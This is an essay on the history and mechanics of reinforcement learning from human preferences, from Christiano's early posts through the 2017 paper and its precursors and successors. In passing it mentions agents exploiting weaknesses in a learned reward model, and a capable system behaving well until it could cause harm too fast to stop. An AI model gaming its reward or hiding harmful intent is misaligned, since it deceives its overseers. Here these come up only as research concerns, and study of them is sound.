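The oldest of the relevant posts, *Approval directed agents*, is probably from late 2014. In it Christiano imagined an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano offered this as an alternative to giving an AI a goal and letting it work out how to get there. A drawback is that Arthur would pass over actions with consequences that Hugh would like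 but could not foresee, which a different agent might find. In a sequel, *Abstract approval-direction*, written after about a year of further thought, Christiano compared the design with one that maximises a formal utility function.

TAMER's agents had followed nearly the same rule since 2009, but Christiano hoped it would avoid the dangers of an agent that pursues a goal of its own. The larger difference is that TAMER's trainers reacted within moments, whereas Christiano's rule relies on the rating Hugh would give after thinking "at length", which he may never actually do.

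Considered judgements take a lot of human effort, and Christiano's *Efficient feedback* addresses this problem. His example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Training it on a database of human answers gives no credit to an answer that differs from the stored one, unless the designers add corrections. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even where it could do better or ought to admit ignorance. Scoring the system's own answers avoids these faults, but those answers change as it learns, so people have to keep judging new ones. Christiano therefore suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the system, with both learning at the same time. He called this "a very straightforward approach" in some sense, and suspected that getting it to work well would be difficult and informative.

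This is the basic 2017 design, with text in place of video, and it is close to the loop that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ran in 2011. But Christiano compared his proposal with work on semi-supervised and active learning and did not mention preference-based reinforcement learning. He may well have reached the idea independently, which suggests that safety researchers came to it separately.

In *Reward engineering*, he proposed training a learner to predict human judgements and using the predictions in place of real feedback. He thought such work was worth doing early because it would probably stay useful even if AI techniques changed. The copy of *Reward engineering* on the website Arbital dates from 24 January 2016 and already links to *Efficient feedback*, so both posts are older than *Concrete Problems*.

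In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano also gave a reason for preferring comparisons that the studies of raters in the crowdsourcing literature don't cover. The agent keeps improving, so an answer that deserves eight out of ten from a beginner may deserve four later on. Scores would therefore need constant adjustment, while a judgement that one answer is better than another stays true. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, probably written in 2015 or 2016, he added that a useful scale has to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent from one judgement to the next, and that these demands conflict. He expected comparisons to be much more promising than scores early in training, when every output is bad. He thought the most important application of the idea was a predictor of human choices, used to train the system that produces the outputs.

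The 2017 algorithm left out that post's proposal to treat the comparison as a game, in which the system wins when the rater prefers its output to another sample from the same system. The game can handle preferences that form a cycle. Suppose that most raters prefer a short answer to a thorough one, a thorough answer to a funny one, and a funny answer to a short one, by the same majority each time. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, so the scores don't show the cycle. If training on the game converges, it converges to a mixture that no single output reliably beats, which in this example means giving each kind of answer a third of the time. Like the framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues, the game is more general than the single score that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, but any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise a single score.

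### What Christiano remembered in 2023

By 2023, RLHF was famous and some people in AI safety blamed it for speeding up AI. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, responded by explaining why he had worked on it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he had described alignment as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do", and guessed that the risk of failing at this made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He thought the simplest plausible way to achieve alignment was to have people evaluate an AI's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train the AI to produce actions that scored well. One alternative was to write down human values as a formula, which nobody knew how to do.

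He did not expect the simple version to be enough, because people are bad at judging consequences and a capable system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was interested in remedies such as iterated amplification, in which people judge difficult work with the help of AI systems they have already trained. But before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. They rejected the approach for these "more boring reasons" and so took no interest in the deeper difficulties. On this account, he built RLHF to remove the practical objection and make work on the deeper problems possible, since the remedies would also have to learn from expensive feedback.

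Christiano was recalling events from six years before, in a post that defended his own work. His earlier writing supports much of his account. In *Efficient feedback*, he gave two reasons for wanting cheaper feedback: several approaches to AI control needed a great deal of human involvement, and the cost was already "a serious obstacle to concrete research". That matches his later description of the work as preparation for harder methods. His January 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, also present a larger programme, in which researchers try to produce an aligned version of whatever AI systems actually work, at nearly the same efficiency. If the aligned version were much worse, developers would have a reason to skimp on alignment.

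The scepticism of other researchers is harder to confirm. The posts show that Christiano thought feedback was too expensive, but not what most of his colleagues thought. *Concrete Problems*, whose authors included Amodei and Christiano, is slight evidence against widespread scepticism because it described reward prediction as feasible. But people who write a paper on AI safety are a poor sample of machine-learning researchers, and the paper was listing proposals, not reporting results on a hard task.

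Christiano recalled that when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a version with "synthetic human feedback", in which a program would answer the comparisons. This would have shown that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using people from the start would be more compelling. Christiano's memory is the only source for this account. The published experiments are consistent with it, because Christiano and colleagues used a program as the judge as well as hired contractors, but they are also consistent with other accounts. If he remembered correctly, the project came close to repeating the simulated judging of APRIL and of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann. The safety argument had not ruled out a simulated judge for a first test, and the project apparently used people to convince an audience.

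### How the paper and the announcements gave the reason

OpenAI and DeepMind put safety first when they announced the work in June 2017. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) opens by saying that one step towards safe AI is to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions", because a simple stand-in for a complex goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. In DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, published a day earlier, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the work as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. They wrote that a person who keeps giving feedback "can spot and correct any undesired behaviours", which they considered crucial to any safety system. Both posts also named practical advantages, and OpenAI, like the paper, claimed only to have scaled up an existing approach.

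*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* has a different emphasis from the company's blog post. Its abstract does not mention safety and presents the method as a way to communicate complex goals to agents that have to be useful in the real world. The introduction also starts with a practical reason, that deep reinforcement learning had succeeded only where the reward was well specified and that overcoming this limit would extend its impact. Safety first comes up in the second paragraph, where Christiano and colleagues link the difficulty of specifying goals to "recent concerns about misalignment", citing *Concrete Problems* among others. A machine-learning conference and a company blog have different readers, so the contrast doesn't show which reason came first for the researchers. It does show that they could justify the method to other researchers without depending on the safety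 argument.

### Four requirements

Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that would handle tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts teach it, scale to large problems, and use feedback sparingly.

Preference-based robotics began with tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, which is why Akrour and colleagues considered swarms. Christiano's safety concern also rules out relying on demonstrations, because nobody can show a system how to do something better than people can. He also worried that people may be unable to recognise good behaviour when they see it. The Future of Life Institute, in an article on his work, gives the example of a person who criticises a computer's chess move and later realises that the computer was right. The 2017 paper has no method for such cases. Debate and the recursive form of the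 approach in Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, are later attempts to help people judge them.

Of the demands on the method, the one for non-expert teachers had the least to do with safety. In *Concrete Problems* the ideal judge spends hours on a detailed inspection, and Hugh considers each action at length. Neither is much like a contractor who has read two sentences of instructions. Anyone who hoped to sell a household robot would have wanted owners to be able to teach it, and Kupcsik and colleagues had already let the person receiving the bottle do the judging. One can still argue that an AI should answer to its users and not only to its engineers, and DeepMind came close to this argument when it asked in its announcement how people can tell a system what they want.

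Safety made the most difference to scale, though mainly to how much of it Christiano and colleagues wanted. A roboticist who has trained an arm to hand over bottles has solved their problem and doesn't particularly need the same method to play Atari. Christiano needed a method that would work on the strongest systems of the day and on their successors. In *Efficient feedback*, he asked for approaches that depend little on the details of the underlying algorithm and get more efficient as algorithms improve, and he repeated this in his January 2017 slides. This was a good reason to go straight to deep reinforcement learning, but not the only possible one. Christiano and colleagues placed their work in a recent trend of scaling up reward learning, and named inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning as areas where other groups were doing it.

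Everyone wanted to use feedback efficiently. APRIL's formula for choosing runs, for example, was designed to make each answer count. Safety researchers had a different reason for wanting this. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano wrote that more human interaction is generally better from the standpoint of control, so he wanted each judgement to go further to make methods with a lot of human involvement practical. A company trying to cut its labelling costs would also want each judgement to go further, but would probably be content with less human involvement overall.

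The four requirements don't include a reward model that an agent can't game, although *Concrete Problems* discussed reward hacking at greater length than any other problem concerning the reward. A method could meet all four and still suffer from overoptimisation. Christiano and colleagues did address the danger elsewhere in their paper, reporting that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

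## How did the 2017 system work?

The system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* plays, collects judgements and fits its reward model at the same time, whereas in Akrour's and Wirth's loops the robot practised, stopped, showed the expert a run and waited for an answer. The 2017 system consists of two kinds of neural network, software that cuts up video, and a growing pool of comparisons.

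### Networks that train together

The two kinds of network are the policy and the reward model. For the robots, the reward model scores an observation together with an action. For Atari it looks at the last four frames of the game instead, and ignores the action. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The policy plays, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total of the numbers that the reward model gives to its steps.
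2. Software cuts pairs of clips out of this play and sends them to a rater.
3. Another program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The policy produced clips, which a human rater compared. The reward model learned from the rater's answers and gave the policy new rewards.

The agent never receives the task's own reward, and Christiano and colleagues also had to hide indirect signs of it. Atari games display the score on the screen, so they covered it with a black block in all seven games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The end of an episode can also reveal information. The walking-robot tasks usually end an episode when the robot falls over. If the rewards are mostly positive, the agent earns more by making the episode last, so it learns to stay on its feet even though no rater has asked for that. Christiano and colleagues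 removed these endings and put a penalty for falling into the true reward, so the agent could learn about the penalty only through comparisons.

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can in principle train the policy, but this reward function changes during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which make better-than-expected actions more likely and had worked with changing rewards before. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots. They kept settings that already worked for ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only TRPO's bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy's actions. Because TRPO allows only small changes at each update, a policy that has settled on one behaviour may not explore enough when the reward changes.

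### From an answer to a reward

The rater sees two clips, each lasting 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, for Atari. The rater can answer left, right, tie or "can't tell", and the software discards any comparison marked "can't tell".

When clip A's score is 1 higher than clip B's, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 0.73 chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show, so the probability becomes

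0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

The correction changes little here, but it matters when the lead is large. Suppose B leads by 10 and a tired rater presses the wrong key. Under the plain formula, a vote for A has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the penalty is 10. If the lead grew to 20, the penalty would be 20, so one slip keeps pushing the model to shrink a lead that other answers may support well. With the 10% assumption, the probability of any answer never falls below 0.05. The penalty for the slip therefore never exceeds about 3.0, and slightly shrinking a large lead barely reduces it.

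The raters never indicate which moment in a clip decided their choice, so the model has to learn this from many comparisons. If raters keep preferring clips in which an enemy ship explodes, whatever else happens in them, the fitting procedure can reduce the total penalty by assigning high rewards to the steps that show explosions.

For the robots, the reward network had two layers of 64 units, with more than 4,000 adjustable weights for 700 answers. A network of that size can memorise the answers without learning anything that carries over to new clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three networks instead of one, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. They held back 1/e of the data, about 37%, to test each network, which is also the share that such a draw misses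 on average. If a network fitted its training answers much better than the held-back ones, it was memorising, and the software raised a penalty on large weights. The target was a held-back loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The Atari networks also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

The system then rescales the output of each network and averages the three. Rescaling is necessary because comparisons fix only the gaps between scores.

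### Which clips to show, and when

The software draws ten candidate pairs for every pair that a rater sees. Each of the three networks predicts which clip the rater would prefer, and the software sends raters the pairs where the predictions vary most. If the networks give clip A a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 chance of winning, the rater's answer will probably add little. If they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, at least one of them is badly wrong. In the conference version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the candidates come from the agent's latest play.

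The raters first compared clips from an untrained policy, which acted at random. These comparisons made up a quarter of the total for the robots and 500 of the 5,500 for Atari. In the Atari runs, the reward model trained on them for 200 passes before the policy started learning, because a policy that starts by following an untrained reward model may learn bad behavior that it never unlearns.

After that, the rate of questions fell. For the robots, it halved after 2 million steps and fell to a quarter after 6 million. For Atari, it fell to a tenth after 45 million frames. Human raters followed this schedule only roughly, since they worked at uneven speeds. Christiano and colleagues wanted a decent reward model early on, but they also needed new answers later, because a better agent reaches situations that nobody has judged. For the same reason, they trained the Atari reward model on only the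 latest 3,000 answers, so by the end of a run with 5,500, the oldest 2,500 were no longer used. APRIL, by contrast, kept every ranking in its archive.

The raters saw little of what the agent did, roughly half a percent in an Atari run. They compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is about five hours of video at 15 steps a second. The agent played for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours.

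### Eight robots and seven games

Most of the published tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to score its performance. They compared three ways of training: on human answers, on answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and directly on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The results with the program's answers show how well the algorithm works when every answer is correct, and the difference between those results and the results with human answers shows how much human error hurts performance.

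The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They included robots with one, two and four legs, as well as a simple pendulum that resembled the problems in earlier research. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400 answers from the program, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues were surprised and suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. The conference version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* adds more mundane explanations, such as slight changes in the relative size of the rewards or the bonus for randomness.

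Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were better. The raters had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only if that didn't settle the choice. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The raters on this task apparently conveyed a better reward than the benchmark's, partly because of the instructions they were given.

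Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that a simpler reward model than a deep network would have been enough for these robot tasks alone, because the true rewards were simple polynomials of the robot's measurements. Atari is a better test because the reward model sees only pixels, and the results were more mixed. With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got near it but learned more slowly. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never caught up, although they improved a lot and often passed the first level of SpaceInvaders.

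On most of the games, training on 5,500 human answers worked about as well as training on 5,500 answers from the program, or slightly worse. It often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer of the program's answers. Christiano and colleagues listed three possible reasons: raters made mistakes, raters working on the same run disagreed, and raters worked at uneven speeds, so that answers arriving in a burst all concerned the same narrow stretch of the agent's play.

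Qbert was the clear failure. The player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, and the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. This may be because 1.7-second clips of the game are too confusing to judge.

The clear win for human feedback was in Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes one, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The program's answers have the same problem because they are based on that score. Human raters tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and the agent that learned from them beat the one trained on the true score with A3C, the baseline algorithm. But DQN, an older algorithm, does about as well as the human-trained agent when it learns from the true score.

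Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Christiano and colleagues found that training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one, so a repeat could have looked quite different. The wins on Ant and Enduro are easier to believe than the small differences on other tasks because each has a plausible explanation. One of the researchers gave the answers on two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

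### Taking the system apart

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the system at a time. The program answered all the questions, 700 per run for the robots and 5,000 or 5,500 for Atari. The ablations therefore measure how much the reward model can learn from each kind of answer, but not which kind is easier for people to give. One variant collected all its comparisons at the start of training and worked badly, a result relevant to overoptimisation.

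In the robot tasks, replacing clips with single frames changed performance a great deal, and matching the full system would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to judge a clip. Christiano and colleagues observed that raters spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, so shortening those clips further saved almost no time. For longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length. They aimed for the shortest clip at which this growth began, which was one to two seconds long.

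The researchers also tested comparisons against scores, by having the program report each clip's exact total reward and training the reward model to predict it. On the robots, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact score contains more information. This was probably because rewards varied widely in scale. Suppose that most clips are worth between 0 and 2 and a few are worth 100. Predicting 90 for a clip worth 100 gives a squared error of 100, while mistaking a clip worth 0 for one worth 2 gives an error of only 4, so the rare clips dominate the training. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the model only has to get the order right. On Atari, the researchers had clipped the rewards so that only their sign mattered, which removed the problem. Comparisons and scores gave clearly different results there, but neither was consistently better.

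This advantage on the robots involved no human error, so it is separate from the one Shah and colleagues measured. It would hold even for a rater who gave perfect marks, at least when the model fits those marks by squared error.

On some tasks, picking the pairs on which the networks disagreed most did worse than picking pairs at random. Confused raters can't explain this, because a program gave the answers. Perhaps the pairs they disagree on most are often unusual and provide little information about the behaviour that matters for the task. Christiano and colleagues called their rule "a crude approximation" and thought that calculating each answer's expected value, as in APRIL, would be better in principle.

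Earlier results on query choice were also mixed. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli found that in mountain car it took more than 500 random questions to match the results of 50 carefully chosen ones. On the acrobot and the bicycle, chosen questions were only slightly better than random ones. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had managed without a rule for choosing questions.

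The ablation of the ensemble is harder to interpret because a single network has no disagreement to measure, so that variant also had to choose its questions at random. Isolating the effect of averaging three networks requires comparing that variant with the one that kept the ensemble but asked random questions. Christiano and colleagues plotted both, along with a variant without the penalty on large weights, but about the ensemble and the penalty they said only that both had helped in early experiments.

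### Where the parts came from

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as APRIL and its 2014 successor from the same group, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Both statements are accurate, but the loop is even closer to the 2016 algorithm of Wirth and colleagues, which assigns a reward to every step. The 2017 paper cites that work only in lists with other papers.

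The idea of using short clips, and the main argument for it, came from Wilson and colleagues. They wrote that an expert should be able to judge snippets instead of whole solutions, and most of their clips were only 10 or 20 steps long. Akrour and colleagues, writing in the same year as Wilson, suggested, as future work, learning from fragments of a run, because an expert might like or dislike a run for one part of it.

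Letting the compared clips start from different states, which Wilson and colleagues did not do, may be the best candidate for a new idea among the components. But it follows quite directly once the model gives a reward to every step. If standing upright is worth more than lying on the ground, a clip that starts with the robot upright should score higher, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm then has to work out which actions lead to standing up. Short clips were available in 2012 and per-step rewards in 2016, so the new part was combining them, which allows different starting states. The combination still had to be tested with people, and Christiano and colleagues helped the raters by telling them to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

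Christiano and colleagues cited *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) for the choice of questions, but the two methods are only partly alike. Daniel and colleagues asked for ratings, favoured attempts that might turn out to be very good, and used the model's uncertainty to decide when to ask. The 2017 system used its rule to choose which pairs to show, and showed them on a fixed schedule. This rule is closer to what Wilson and colleagues called "Query by Disagreement", which draws two policies that both fit the answers so far and asks about a starting state from which they behave differently. Wilson and colleagues likened their method to query-by-committee, a method from the 1990s in which several classifiers vote and a person labels the cases on which they disagree.

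The assumption that 10% of answers are random also had forerunners. In Wilson and colleagues' model, the expert errs when two clips are hard to tell apart, and the errors vanish as the difference grows. *Interactive Robot Education*, a 2013 workshop paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, dealt with wrong answers caused by the expert's mistakes or disinterest. Christiano and colleagues made the simplest assumption of this kind, a constant rate of careless answers.

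In the table below, "new combination" means that a part already existed elsewhere and the 2017 system put it to a new use. "New scale" means that an earlier preference-learning system had used the part for the same purpose on smaller problems. No part meets the definition of a new idea, and "new framing" doesn't apply to parts of an algorithm.

| Component | Source credited in the 2017 paper | Nearest earlier source | What differed in 2017 | Verdict |
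|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of judging, fitting and training | APRIL and its 2014 successor | Wirth and colleagues | Pixels and dozens of joints instead of small control tasks | New scale |
| Policy trained by A2C or TRPO | The published algorithms | The policy update of Wirth and colleagues | Deep networks and millions of steps | New scale |
| Deep reward model with a score for every step | None | RankNet's scoring network and the per-step reward of Wirth and colleagues | Both in one system | New combination |
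| Cross-entropy loss on summed rewards | Bradley and Terry | RankNet | Sums over clips instead of scores for web pages | New combination |
| 10% random answers | None | Akrour and colleagues | A constant error rate added to the Bradley-Terry formula | New combination |
| Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | Wilson and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | No shared starting state | New combination |
| Ensemble of three networks | None; named as a difference from APRIL | The sampled policies of Wilson and colleagues | Networks trained on resampled answers instead of Bayesian samples | New combination |
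| Held-out data and penalty on large weights | None | Ordinary machine-learning practice | Applied to a reward model | New combination |
| Questions chosen by disagreement | Daniel and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Disagreement about the rater's choice instead of about behaviour | New combination |
| Questions spaced out as training goes on | None | Daniel and colleagues | A fixed schedule over millions of steps instead of a test of uncertainty | New scale |
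| Training that doesn't wait for answers | None; named as a difference from APRIL | TAMER | The rater judges recorded clips instead of watching live | New combination |

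## Was learning tasks with no programmatic objective new?

Every part of the 2017 system was an existing idea, but the system could still have put those ideas to a new use. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the ultimate purpose of human interaction is to solve tasks for which no reward function exists, and they demonstrated this by teaching a simulated robot to do backflips. Earlier researchers may have had the same aim, and some may already have achieved it.

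### Swarms and patients

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid relying on a simulator. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the swarm does, and real robots differ slightly from one another because manufacturing is imprecise, so a simulation can mislead. They were also motivated by the lack of a reward function. They wrote that the expert "can hardly impersonate the swarm robot" and usually doesn't know what behaviour to ask of it. They compared the problem to designing an ant so that the colony gets its work done.

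A year later, in the APRIL paper, Akrour and colleagues put this reason first. An expert in swarm robotics can hardly write a reward function, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, and can hardly demonstrate the behaviour either, which rules out inverse reinforcement learning. But the expert can usually rank the behaviours the robots show.

The expert lacks a reward for the individual robot, though a score for the group can be easy to write. Akrour and colleagues wrote one in 2011 for their experiment with two robots. The program that stood in for the expert counted only the arena tiles that either robot explored while the two were within 100 units of each other. This count is a programmatic objective, but it doesn't specify what a robot should do at a given moment, when its infrared sensors can barely distinguish its partner from an obstacle.

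Later work suggests that the 2012 claim was too strong for swarms as a whole. Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) wrote that the automatic design of swarm software had so far relied on an objective function for each mission, so designers can evidently write them. Their own method instead learned from demonstrations of the desired collective behaviour, and it produced working software for four missions in simulation and on physical robots. A person may be able to demonstrate what the swarm should do without being able to show what an individual robot should do.

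Fürnkranz and colleagues had a different objection to reward functions. In many tasks a programmer can write one, but the numbers in it are arbitrary. In football, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. Their main example was an earlier study that applied ordinary reinforcement learning to simulated chemotherapy. Its reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death, and the researchers who chose these numbers acknowledged that their choices strongly influenced the results.

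For example, suppose a harsher dose improves the expected tumour score by 5 points but raises the chance of death by 5 percentage points. If death counts as −60 points, the extra risk subtracts 3 points and the harsher dose scores higher. If death counts as −120, the extra risk subtracts 6 points and the gentler dose scores higher, even though the medical facts are the same.

Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore compared simulated treatments without adding their outcomes together. They preferred a treatment that the patient survived to one that the patient did not. If the patient survived both, they preferred one only if its worst toxicity and final tumour size were both no worse than the other's. Otherwise they preferred neither. They trained a policy on 1,000 simulated patients, and when tested on 200 others it had a lower death rate than random dosing or any fixed dose.

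Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on nearly the same simulated disease in the same year, and wrote that neither of their two test problems had a reward function. But their simulated expert added tumour size to toxicity, so it treated a unit of each as equally bad. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of arbitrary weighting.

The 2017 method doesn't entirely avoid it either. A reward model fitted to comparisons still assigns a number to every outcome, though that number now depends on raters' choices. If raters preferred survival to death in all 100 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model would fit their choices best with an infinite gap between the two scores. In practice, the penalty on large weights would keep the gap finite, so its size would depend partly on the designers' settings.

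### Earlier experiments without a formula

These researchers wanted to handle tasks with no usable reward function, but they tested their algorithms with programs as judges, mostly for reproducibility. This works only for tasks whose goal someone has already written in code. Two other experiments came closer to their aim.

In 2012, Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues, in *Direct Value Learning*, taught a physical robot to follow another robot using its camera. Some of them also belonged to the group that developed APRIL. Their method relies on the fact that a good situation tends to get worse under a careless controller. They placed the follower directly behind the leader and told both robots to drive straight ahead. Small differences in the wheels made the two drift apart, and the follower lost sight of the leader after an average of about 53 steps, or roughly 26 seconds.

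Meunier and colleagues then assumed that every earlier moment in a run was better than every later one. A run of 128 steps gives 8,128 such pairs, and 11 runs give 89,408, none of which anyone had to judge. They used these pairs to fit a linear score for camera images, with the same kind of optimisation as the ranking SVM. The robot then chose the turns that would have led to higher scores. When the leader also swerved to avoid obstacles, the robot kept up for more than 60 steps in about 40% of the trials.

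This is a modest result, but nobody had written a reward for following, or even a routine for recognising the other robot. Nobody had expressed a preference either; the method used the order of events in place of human judgement. This works only when the task has a good starting position that someone can set up by hand.

Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) provide the clearer precedent. They trained a physical robot to hand a bottle to people, including people who were running, using comparisons made by the recipients. There is no obvious formula for a comfortable handover to a runner. Neither the aim nor carrying it out with real people was therefore new in 2017. The remaining step was to use deep networks and to learn behaviour that a designer had not first reduced to a few parameters.

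### Hidden rewards in 2017

Most of the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* did not test learning without a programmatic objective, because each task had a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent. In the Atari games, they blacked out the scores, which the reward model could otherwise have learned to read, and stopped telling the agents when they had lost a life or when a game had ended, so each agent saw one continuous game. They also removed a penalty for large torques, the turning forces of the motors, from the robots' true rewards. Raters can't see torque in a video, so the penalty was a poor match for their preferences.

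Although the true reward was hidden, it existed, and it resembled what the contractors were told to look for. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to give first priority to the robot's centre moving to the right and to use height to break rough ties. For Reacher, a robot arm, they were told that staying at a middling distance from the target was better than being near for part of the clip and far for the rest. A programmer could turn either instruction into a few lines of code. The contractors supplied perception, since they had to work out from a video information the simulator already had, and some judgement about what counts as a tie.

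Starting with benchmarks let the researchers fix the settings there and reuse them for new behaviours, which makes it less likely that they tuned the system until the backflip worked.

### The backflip and the formula

Christiano and colleagues demonstrated three behaviours for which the benchmarks had no reward:

- Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.
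- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of the game, although changes in the background confused it.

The researchers made all of these comparisons themselves. The contractors' instructions include a version of Enduro in which the aim is to stay level with other cars, but according to the paper, its authors gave the feedback for the behaviours it reports. They judged success by whether the agents met a goal stated in ordinary language, not by a score, and published videos so that others could judge too. People who know both the algorithm and what they want to see are probably unusually good teachers. The 2017 experiments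 therefore showed that hired non-experts could teach tasks with known rewards and that researchers could teach tasks without them, but not that hired non-experts could teach tasks without known rewards.

The paper's introduction says it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for such behaviours. For the backflip, the researchers had in fact done it. OpenAI published the following reward for Hopper in a footnote to its announcement:

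reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide)

Here backroll is the speed at which the robot's body rotates backwards, height is how high the body is, and backslide is the speed at which it travels backwards. Effort is larger when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving. If the body rotates at 4, its height is 1.5, the effort is 2 and the backslide is 1, the reward is 4 × 1.7, or 6.8. Lowering the height to 1 reduces the reward to 6.2. The formula rewards fast backward rotation and has no term for completing a turn or landing on the foot. Good landings presumably help only because a robot that has fallen over can't keep rotating.

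This reward took two hours to write and it worked, although OpenAI described the result as "a lot less elegant" than the backflip learned from feedback. The learned version took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. This is only weak evidence that feedback works better, because OpenAI compared one hand-written formula with one learned backflip, and the people who judged the elegance had built the feedback method. Another two hours of work on the formula might have closed the gap.

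Writing the formula, however, required knowing which of the robot's measurements gives the body's rotation and how to combine it with the others, while the rater only had to know what a good backflip looks like. A formula would probably have worked for the other two behaviours as well. A simulator can detect which foot is touching the ground, and a rule that punishes any change in the number of cars overtaken would come close to the goal in Enduro. So the 2017 demonstrations show that comparisons can be quicker and more convenient than programming, but not that they succeed where programming is impossible. Compared with the handovers, the 2017 work was new in its scale.

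### Why text is a better test

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended this line of work to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wrote that researchers had so far applied deep reward learning only to relatively simple simulated environments, and they wanted to use it where "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". They started with a language model, a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict the next word, and adjusted it using a reward model fitted to human choices.

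"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" compared training on human choices with training on an automatic score. The task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy tone. One language model was trained to maximise the output of a classifier, which had learned from Amazon reviews to estimate how likely a text was to be positive. Another was trained on 5,000 human choices, each made by picking the best of four continuations. Raters preferred the second model's text for 77% of the passages. A better classifier might have done better, since this one had learned from product reviews and may have misjudged fiction. But any such classifier would also be trained on examples, because nobody has a formula for happy prose.

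Summarisation is a more useful task, and researchers did have a formula for it. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Its simplest version is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. If the reference is "the plane is stuck in China", the false summary "the plane is not stuck in China" contains all six words and scores 100%. The accurate summary "bad weather has grounded the aircraft in Chongqing" shares only "the" and "in", and scores 33%.

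*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured how often ROUGE agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. It agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. The paper's reward models agreed with people 62% of the time on the second group. ROUGE was therefore less useful on the better summaries, which matter most for further training.

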